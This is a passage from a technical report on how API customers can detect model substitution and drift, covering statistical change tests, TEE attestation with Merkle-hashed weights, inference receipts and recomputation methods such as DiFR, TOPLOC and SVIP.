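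When a fallback model answers, the response identifies that model, marks the point where it took over, and lists each attempt in the usage record. Three details can mislead a customer's software.

- A refusal has the same status code as a successful request, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it.
- If the classifier stops a streamed answer halfway through, the start of the stream has already named the original model. The software has to read the later entries to find out which model finished the answer.
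- After a fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These later responses name the model but do not contain the marker for a switch.

In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default, and the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says biology and AI development requests currently go to Opus 5, and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't type can cause a switch.

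OpenAI introduced similar rerouting in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2 and could reroute some legitimate work by mistake. The API's request logs showed which model answered, but at first only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool notified users of the rerouting. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes earlier complaints from ChatGPT users about a separate system that moved emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model.

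For its current cybersecurity models, OpenAI blocks access through the API instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious requests may return an error and that repeated ones can lead to suspension. OpenAI may suspend a whole company because of one user if the company does not give each user a separate identifier. Some of OpenAI's aliases also lead to different models depending on which access OpenAI has approved for the customer.

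### Variation under a single name

OpenAI used to give customers some information about the systems behind a model name. Some of its responses include a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that handled the request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether this code was stable enough to show that a later user had reached the same system as an earlier one. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, always with temperature 0 and the same seed.

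| Model name | Share with the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The 129 codes for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 do not mean that OpenAI served 129 different models under that name, since a new code may reflect a different group of machines or a small software update. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code represents. A customer who set an alarm for every new code would get constant alarms. The gpt-4o name shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which suggests it was an alias for that snapshot. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

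Ristea and Mavroudis argue that safety auditors have the same problem as customers. An auditor's finding applies to the system the auditor tested, and a model name does not show whether the public is still using that system. *Silent Updates* (2026) makes a similar point about compliance documents, which may describe a system that customers no longer receive.

Other researchers found that their results changed while the model's name stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. A measure of the model's influence on other AI agents averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers conclude that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. But the zeros could also have appeared because the format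 of the model's answers changed and the researchers' software failed to read them, which would require a much smaller change by OpenAI.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes drift in a Claude model of the 4.6 generation. In June, the model used its optional reasoning step in 59% of runs. When the researchers later tried to reproduce the June behaviour by requesting maximum effort, it reasoned in every run. One of the biases they measured had halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. They recommend recording the date of each test as well as the model's name.

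Before blaming the provider for a changed answer, a customer needs to know how often the same model answers a repeated question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. At those rates, a customer who repeats 200 questions could see 6 to 14 changed answers even if the provider has not changed the model.

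### Methods for detecting change, and their cost

A customer who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This doesn't require a trusted copy of the model, but the tests have to be cheap enough to repeat for months.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, with the log probabilities of the top candidates. They collect ten responses from each of two periods, average each token's log probability, and calculate

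S = average over all tokens of |mean in the first period − mean in the second period|

In the refund example, the four log probabilities are −0.45, −1.60, −1.95 and −3.95. If they later averaged −0.50, −1.50, −1.92 and −3.75, the differences would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.20, and S would be about 0.10. A permutation test, like the one used to compare an endpoint with a reference model, then shows whether chance could explain a value that large.

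The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by retraining them slightly, adding noise or deleting weights. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
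| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be deleted. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting the ten responses needed for a comparison takes ten hours.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so these figures do not show that either host broke a promise.

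Log-probability tracking also has two gaps that matter to the retailer. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do not. The method is also poorly suited to intermittent faults. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is a 92% chance that ten responses would all come from the right one.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. Suppose each has a probability of 50%, and a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.2. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises only to 55%, but at temperature 0.1 it rises to 88%, which a few repeated requests can reveal. B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities,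 and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. The researchers used it on 131 endpoints. It depends on a low temperature, so it does not suit models that reject this setting.

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, which let a tester combine evidence over time. The tester converts each day's result into a number that averages no more than 1 if nothing has changed, then multiplies the running product by that number. If the alarm sounds only when the product reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. Five days in a row with a value of 2 would set off the alarm, because 2⁵ is 32.

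### A monitoring routine for the retailer

The retailer mostly needs to know whether its refund system still makes the right decisions. The retailer could run 200 past cases through the system every night and plot the score on a control chart, a graph with limits that normal results should rarely cross. If the system usually gets 90% right, the standard error is 2.1 points, and limits of three standard errors would be about 84% and 96%. If its true accuracy fell to 85%, the score would drop below the lower limit on only about three nights in ten. Averaging seven nights raises the lower limit to about 87.6%, and the average would almost certainly fall below it. Since the same cases come up every night, the scores may vary less than this calculation suggests, so the retailer should first measure the variation over a few weeks of normal service.

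Counting specific failures in live traffic works better for rare faults. Suppose the retailer makes 10,000 requests a day and normally gets 50 tool calls with an invalid format, give or take about seven. A fault that caused invalid calls in another 0.8% of requests would add 80, which would be obvious within a day. The retailer could also count refusals, unexpected characters and unusually short answers. These counts would not detect a fault that produced well-formed but wrong decisions, so the nightly cases are still necessary.

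When the retailer itself changes models, it can use a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version first. If that share is 5% of 10,000 daily requests, the new version receives 500 a day. If 80% of requests normally succeed, one day's result has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, the same as the 500-question test, so the retailer should wait about two weeks before trusting a small difference. A canary release cannot reveal a change that the provider makes to both versions at once.

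Good records make it possible to investigate a complaint after the event, as Laurenzo could because she had the session files. For each request, the retailer should keep:

- the time, the platform and the provider's request ID
- the model name it requested and the one in the response
- the versions of its own prompt and client library
- the reason the answer stopped, and any fallback attempts
- the token counts, including reasoning tokens if the provider reports them

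It also needs the text of at least a sample of conversations. These contain shoppers' personal details, so it should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

Finally, the retailer needs somewhere else to send requests when an alarm is real. Anthropic's automatic fallback responds only to safety refusals, so the retailer has to build its own for overloaded servers and falling quality. In August 2025, a customer with a working Bedrock account could have moved its Sonnet 4 traffic there and avoided most of the misrouting. The retailer should run its 200 cases on the backup in advance, check that its quota can handle the full load, and pass refund cases to staff if both services fail.

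## Hardware attestation of the served model

The retailer's tests measure behaviour, and two different sets of weights can behave almost identically. Some hosts now offer evidence from the hardware. Recent server chips can set aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area with encrypted memory, designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. In remote attestation, the chip signs a report of which software started in the TEE, and a customer can check that report over the internet.

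### What the chip signs

Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Hosts can therefore run ordinary programs inside one, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. Nvidia's recent AI chips have a similar protected mode.

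When the virtual machine starts, the processor records hashes, called measurements, of the machine's firmware, operating system and start-up settings. On request, the processor signs these measurements with a key that is not supposed to leave the chip (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Audits*). The chipmaker certifies this key, so anyone can tell genuine signed measurements from forged ones.

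But a model's weights are usually too large to include in what the processor measures at startup. The serving software loads them from disk later, so an ordinary attestation report would be the same whichever weights the software loaded. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in TEEs, describes a solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but Tinfoil has published the code for its packaging tool, Modelwrap, so outsiders can repeat the packaging step.

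### One hash for the whole model

Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds a hash tree (Merkle tree) that reduces the image to a single 32-byte hash called the root.

Suppose the image has only four blocks, each containing two numbers. A toy hash of two numbers x and y is the last two digits of 3x + 7y. The table shows what happens when someone changes the first number in block 3 from 30 to 31.

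| Part of the tree | Calculated from | Original hash | Hash after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12 and 5 | 71 | 71 |
| Block 2 | 8 and 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Block 3 | 30 and 4, later 31 and 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Block 4 | 9 and 17 | 46 | 46 |
| Left pair | Hashes of blocks 1 and 2 | 61 | 61 |
| Right pair | Hashes of blocks 3 and 4 | 76 | 85 |
| Root | Left pair and right pair | 15 | 78 |

A computer can check block 3 without reading blocks 1, 2 and 4. It hashes block 3, combines the result with block 4's hash (46) and then with the left pair's hash (61), and compares the answer with the root. With this toy hash, unlike SHA-256, an attacker could easily find another block that leads to 15.

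Modelwrap uses four-kilobyte blocks and combines 128 hashes at a time instead of two. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but checking any one takes at most five hash calculations. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, because each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash.

Tinfoil puts the root hash in the start-up settings that the processor measures. A Linux feature called dm-verity then checks each block against that hash as a program reads it from disk. If a block does not match, the serving software gets an error instead of the data. The measured software therefore cannot read any other weights from that image, so the signed report identifies the weights even before the machine loads them. This requires no changes to the serving software. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

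Checking a publisher's signature once, before loading, would be weaker, because someone who controls the rest of the machine could alter the disk after the check but before the software reads the file.

Verification with dm-verity makes loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but the server usually loads the model only when it starts. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity doesn't affect speed. Preparing the image for Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes, took 13 minutes.

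An eight-bit copy of a model has a different root from the 16-bit original, so attestation can detect a substitution that statistical tests often miss. But the serving software can also convert weights to lower precision after loading them, so the customer has to check that the measured settings rule this out. The attestation report for a server with Kimi's faulty tool-call parser would have looked normal, because the report identifies the software that is running but doesn't show whether it works well.

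For an open model, the retailer can run Modelwrap itself and compare the resulting root with the one in the report. For a closed model, it can check that the root stays the same from month to month, but only the model maker can confirm which model the root belongs to.

### Tying the report to the connection

The retailer's client software has to check the report before it sends a shopper's message. A complete check works as follows.

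1. When the TEE starts, it creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
2. The client sends the TEE a random number.
3. The processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the random number and the TEE's public key. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
4. The client checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates and rejects outdated firmware or a machine in debugging mode.
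5. The client compares the measurements with a public record of the approved software and model.
6. The client encrypts the message so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe a small company's journal app that sends work to a model on Microsoft Azure. The app checks evidence from AMD, Nvidia and the virtual machine's start-up record, and sends nothing if any check fails. The values it accepts are part of its open-source code, so the company cannot change them without visibly releasing a new version.

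The last step, encrypting each message to the key in the report, prevents a relay attack. Suppose a dishonest host has one genuine machine running the full model and 99 ordinary machines running a cheaper one. The host could forward each customer's request for a report to the genuine machine, return an authentic report containing the customer's random number, and then send the customer's messages to the other 99. Those machines cannot read messages encrypted to the genuine machine's key.

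Each of the other links also matters.

| Missing link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Root hash in the measured settings | The report identifies the software but not the weights |
| Check on every read | The host can swap the files after start-up |
| Processor's signature | The host can write the report itself |
| Random number | The host can reuse a report from before it changed the machine |
| Public record | The customer knows which software is running but not what it does |
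| Connection key in the report | A genuine report from one machine can cover for another |
| GPU's own report | The model may run on an unprotected GPU |

The public record is useful only if outsiders can connect the measurements to source code they can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that whoever builds the program could add a leak that is not in the source. It recommends a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical file.

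### Whose secrets each design protects

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguish between two aims. A customer wants to hide its prompts and answers from the host, and a model maker wants to hide its weights. A system can achieve one aim without the other.

To protect the weights, the maker stores them encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. The TEE sends its signed report to the key server, which releases the key only if the report is acceptable. The maker checks the report here, and the customer may never see one. If the host decrypts customers' messages before passing them to the TEE, it can read them even though the weights remain protected.

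The paper treats verification by the customer as optional and recommends a general-purpose program that can load many different models. That program's measurement would be the same for every model, so a customer who wanted to identify the model would also need something like Tinfoil's root hash.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a user's own device. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and the device sends its request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. This is meant to keep the user's data from Apple. Users are not buying access to a named model, so proof of the model's identity matters less to them than to the retailer. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Apple is extending the system to Google's data centres, where it will use Intel's and Nvidia's protections.

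Google's Private AI Compute has a similar aim but is harder to check. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Google keeps the code closed and offers no compiled program for outsiders to inspect.

| Design | Customer's data | Maker's weights | Can the customer verify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Protected | Protected if the owner encrypts the disk | Yes, if the weights are public; otherwise only that the model has not changed |
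| Pattern Labs and Anthropic (a design paper) | Protected if messages stay encrypted up to the TEE | Protected | Only if the operator adds this |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Protected | Not the main aim | The device verifies the server software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Protected, according to Google | Not the main aim | Not independently |

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that none of these systems offers the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption between two people. Users still have to trust, among others, the chipmaker and any system that scans conversations for abuse.

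### What customers could buy in late 2026

Among the large model makers, Cohere had gone furthest with hardware attestation by December 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company added TEEs, at no extra charge, to Model Vault, its service for customers who want a dedicated copy of a Cohere model. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, and Intel's verification service compares each machine with approved values when it starts. Kerner found it unclear whether verification also happens for each request. Until Cohere publishes the serving software, as it plans to, customers can match a report with approved values but cannot read what the approved software does with their data.

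OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November. The product is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers will stay encrypted outside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". OpenAI presents this as data protection, so it is unclear whether customers will be able to confirm the exact model.

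In September, Anthropic announced enterprise safeguards that keep stored data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and send alerts from automatic monitoring directly to the customer. This limits what Anthropic's staff can see but gives the customer no evidence of which weights produced an answer.

The big cloud companies mostly sell the components. AWS, Google and Azure all rent out TEEs. In June 2026, Google also announced protected machines with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 chips, which were in preview, and free software that encrypts prompts until they reach a verified TEE. The retailer could use these to run an open model and attest the whole system itself, but it would need engineers to build and maintain the system.

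For open models, it could instead buy from a specialist such as Tinfoil, NEAR AI or Phala. These services are still small. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

### The cost in speed

Attestation itself adds little work, because a client can check a report once and then send many requests over the same connection. The main source of overhead is encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU.

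*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured the GPU's own arithmetic in protected mode at 99.8% of normal speed on Nvidia's B300. But vLLM lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. vLLM normally moves data while the GPU is calculating, but in protected mode these transfers have to wait for one another.

Protection reduces output by a larger percentage on faster chips. If each step takes nine milliseconds of arithmetic and protection adds one millisecond of waiting, for example, the machine loses 10% of its output. On a chip three times as fast, the arithmetic takes three milliseconds and the wait still takes one, so the loss is 25%.

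Better software can avoid much of this performance loss. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3% on Nvidia's B200 with a well-configured system, compared with 30 to 40% with standard serving software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells such systems. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected performance on the older H100, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

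A host that loses 26% of its output needs 35% more machines for the same traffic, while one that loses 2% needs only 2% more. Customers should therefore expect a host that has tuned its software to charge a modest premium at most.

TEEs without a protected GPU are far too slow for most services. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model inside an AWS enclave, which had only CPUs. The model produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU.

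### Claims and what outsiders could verify

Miller also runs *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests the evidence private inference services provide. In a May 2026 version, one of 22 entries across four services passed every automatic check.

That result makes the services look worse than they were. Seven of the failures were models that the registry could not reach or that had no attestation. The registry found none of the expected evidence for four more of Tinfoil's entries, although a separate manual audit gave Tinfoil the registry's higher rating. Four NEAR AI models passed every check except the one on the machine behind the gateway, and NEAR AI also earned the higher rating for customers who used a particularly strict client.

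Some of the problems were serious, though. All the Phala models sold through a service called RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in remotely with full control. The attestation reports recorded this accurately, but a customer who checked only the signatures would have missed it. Phala's own verification tool read signed statements from Nvidia and Intel without checking the signatures. The registry used the same code, so some of its passes are less reliable too.

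The registry also records a model substitution on 5 May, when a client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI's service and was routed to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The client detected this by comparing the model name in the evidence with the one it had requested. The service may have redirected an old name to a newer model, but a client that checked only for a genuine TEE would have accepted the answer.

In November, Miller described two security incidents, one at Phala and one at NEAR AI. A researcher had planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers, and someone used them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, which Miller believes would otherwise have stopped the attack. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked, but between 6 and 8 November an attacker got in through flaws in the software inside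 it. A valid attestation report would have correctly listed that vulnerable software.

At Venice, which resells access to other companies' TEEs, the key used to encrypt each answer travelled outside the encrypted message, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have replaced the key with their own and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed this weakness.

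Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that most of these services share, and of no bug bounty that covers the services. Public code lets customers check a service, but most will depend on someone else having checked it competently.

### Receipts for individual answers

An attestation report describes a machine, usually as it was when it started. A retailer may also want evidence about one particular answer, for example if a shopper disputes a refund decision three months later. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a standard format for such evidence.

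The TEE would sign a receipt for each request, normally smaller than a kilobyte. The receipt would contain hashes of the model, the request, the answer and the machine's attestation report, along with the time and an optional random number from the customer. The retailer could hash its stored request and answer and compare the results with the receipt, since the hashes would differ if anyone had altered a single character.

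The receipt is trustworthy only if the signing key belongs to the attested machine. On Intel's chips, the attestation report has a 64-byte field that the software can fill, and Tsyrulnikov suggests using it for a hash of the signing key, the connection key and a random number. The customer also has to verify the report, because software outside a TEE could produce a receipt in the same format.

The draft details the limits of even a fully verified receipt. The software inside the TEE writes the model's hash into the receipt, so the customer needs separate evidence, such as Tinfoil's root hash, that the software loaded that model. The two message hashes identify a request and an answer but do not prove that the model produced the answer from the request. The first version has no place for a GPU's report, so it cannot show that the GPU was in protected mode. No receipt can prove that the host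 deleted the customer's data.

The draft is one company's proposal, not an IETF standard, and expires on 6 January 2027 unless its author renews it. Some services have already started without a common format. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises signed receipts and a single verification tool for its own models and those of six other providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

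Every attestation report depends on the secrecy of the keys inside the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain those keys. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device to observe the data passing between the processor and its memory. The device costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

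The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and also broke the protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. They then used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation, so that AI software could run unprotected and still appear to be in a TEE.

Intel says in its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its technology is still not designed to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix.

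Key extraction matters most to customers who distrust the company that owns the machines, because that company could extract a key from one server and use it to sign false reports for a cheaper model on any other. Encrypting messages to the key in the report would not help, because the host could put its own key there. Customers therefore cannot rely on attestation alone to rule out model substitution by an unknown reseller that owns the hardware.

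An attack that requires attaching a device to the server matters much less to a customer whose provider rents machines in a large cloud company's data centre, because the provider's staff and remote hackers have no physical access to the server. The attacker would need help from someone inside the data centre. An attacker could still use a stolen key to produce false reports elsewhere, so a cautious customer could accept reports only from chips that the cloud company has confirmed are in its own buildings.

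Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommendations from the research organisation RAND that the weights of particularly dangerous models also be protected against physical attacks, because the likely thieves include governments. For refund messages, the retailer can reasonably accept the remaining risk if it knows who owns the building and the machines.

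## Checking answers by recomputation or cryptographic proof

Attestation depends on keys stored in a chip, and the chip's owner may be able to extract them. A customer who does not want to rely on the hardware can have someone repeat the calculation, or ask the host for a cryptographic proof that it ran the right model.

A checker can repeat a service's calculation, but even an honest service does not always give the same answer. The checker could require an exact match if the service used the fixed hardware and batch-independent software that Thinking Machines Lab tested. Most hosts use varied chips and software, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that tolerates small rounding differences.

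### Recomputing an answer with the same seed

The checker needs the model's weights, the full prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the random seed. Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The noise follows a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win as often as its probability requires. The seed fixes the noise, so a checker with the same seed gets the same random numbers as the host. The test, Token-DiFR, then calculates for each token

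DiFR score = highest total on the checker's copy − total for the token the host returned

The table applies this to the refund example at temperature 1.

| Candidate | Model's score | Noise | Total | DiFR score if the host returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 1.3 | 2.65 | 0.05 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.2 |

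If rounding on an honest host's chip lowered the first total by 0.03 and raised the second by 0.03, the host would escalate the case and get a DiFR score of only 0.05. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two totals are nearly tied, so mismatches from honest hosts are rare and mostly small. An altered model can also change the choice when the totals are not close.

For Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of an honest host's tokens matched the checker's. A four-bit copy still matched on 92%, but its mismatches were larger. One in 100 of its tokens had a mismatch score of 1.04 or more, while only one in 1,000 honest tokens scored above 0.12.

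Because most tokens match even when the host runs the wrong model, the checker averages the scores over many tokens. It flags the host if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs. The checker can process a finished answer in a single pass, typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

The table shows how well Token-DiFR detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

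| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Eight-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A few refund answers would therefore be enough to detect four-bit weights, but not the small temperature change. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change when the checker used the same type of chip and the same software as the host. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its tokens. If a service used it, the host would also need to record how it accepted or replaced each draft token so that the checker could verify the output.

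At temperature 0, the model does not choose tokens at random, so the checker does not need a seed or the host's cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per host. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the eight-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference.

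A dishonest host could serve the real model only when the temperature is 0. Some honest hosts cannot take a temperature-0 test, because Moonshot's parameter check requires hosts of its reasoning models to reject temperatures other than 1. Checking ordinary traffic therefore usually requires the seed. If the host saves it, a checker can test any logged request later, as the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* points out. This would help the retailer if a shopper disputed a refund decision months afterwards. Without seeds, a checker with the weights can use a statistical test such as *API-TAIL*.

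### Summaries of the model's internal state

Other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing each token. In TOPLOC, the host records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and sends them in compressed form. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares its activations with the host's. The checker doesn't need the random seed, and such summaries typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token.

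Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations by a random projection that both sides can reproduce. It detected four-bit weights after two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Matching activations show that the host ran the text through the right model, but not that the model generated it. A host could generate an answer with a cheap model, then run the right model over it to produce the activation summary. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as generating the answer with the right model. But they also report that processing finished text is several times faster than generating it, so a host with a very cheap substitute might still save money.

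*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for customers who cannot hold the model's weights. A platform that connects customers with hosts trains small neural networks to recognise one model's activations. It gives the customer a secret and the host an encoded version of it. For each prompt, the host combines the encoded secret with the model's activations and returns a summary of about four kilobytes. The customer computes a result from the summary, uses the secret to calculate what that result should be, and compares the two.

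For individual prompts, SVIP wrongly rejected an honest host 3 to 4.4% of the time and accepted a substitute less than 3% of the time. Combining 30 prompts would reduce both error rates to below one in 100,000. But the substitutes in these tests were much smaller models, which are easier to detect than a quantized copy. A host could also pass the check by running the prompt through the real model and having another model write the answer, because the summary comes from the prompt alone.

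| Method | What the host must provide | What the checker must hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed and sampling method, or nothing extra at temperature 0 | Weights, prompt and answer | One pass of the model over each checked answer |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | Weights, prompt and answer | The same pass, plus the extra data |
| SVIP | A four-kilobyte summary per prompt | A secret and small networks that use 1.4 gigabytes of memory | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt, plus training by the platform |

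The platform must replace SVIP's secret every 400 to 600 prompts because a host that sees enough prompts can learn to imitate the summaries. Customers must also trust the platform to keep the secrets from the host.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes another way for the customer to avoid holding the weights. The customer splits the work between two servers and checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes. For Llama 2 70B, the customer stores 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. The method also hides the prompt if the two servers do not collude, but it works only for open models.

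### Checking one answer in a hundred

A checker does not have to recompute everything. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 answers, 5% of them from the wrong model, and has 1% of them recomputed at random. Of the 100 checked answers, about five should be wrong. The chance that none of them is wrong is

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006, or 0.6%

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the wrong answers are. If 1% of answers were wrong, 100 checks would find none of them 37% of the time, and the retailer would need about 460 checks to reduce that chance to 1%.

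This assumes that a check always detects a wrong answer. If short answers made detection harder, so that each check caught only 60% of wrong answers, 100 checks would find no wrong answers 4.8% of the time. Checks can also give false alarms, so the retailer should act on the number of alarms and not on a single one, as with the statistical tests.

The host must not know in advance which answers the retailer will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model partly on answers from untrusted computers and used TOPLOC to check them in this way. The project paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Validators could check work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it, and could reduce their work further by checking only a random sample.

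Penalties make sampling more effective. If a host saves one cent by cheating on an answer and has a 1% chance of being checked, any penalty above $1 makes cheating unprofitable on average.

### Who can recompute a closed model's answers

The retailer cannot recompute an answer from Claude or GPT because it does not have the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that customers of closed models also lack the full context and the sampling seed. The context may include a system prompt and reasoning text that the provider doesn't show.

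The model maker has all of this and can check its own traffic. Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on simulated faults that disrupted 1% of token choices, so it could have helped Anthropic find the 2025 fault that made likely tokens disappear. But a maker's check of its own service gives customers no independent evidence.

An outside auditor could provide that evidence if the maker gave it controlled access to the weights. The retailer would supply a sample of its stored requests and answers, and the maker would supply the matching seeds and hidden text. The auditor could then recompute the answers on machines inside the maker's secure facilities and report the results without taking a copy of the model.

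The *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed recomputation and other ways for outsiders to check AI systems without unrestricted access to weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can simulate a graphics chip's rounding and reproduce its results exactly. An auditor could use this software to recompute a host's output and require every token to match, even if the host does not use slower, deterministic software.

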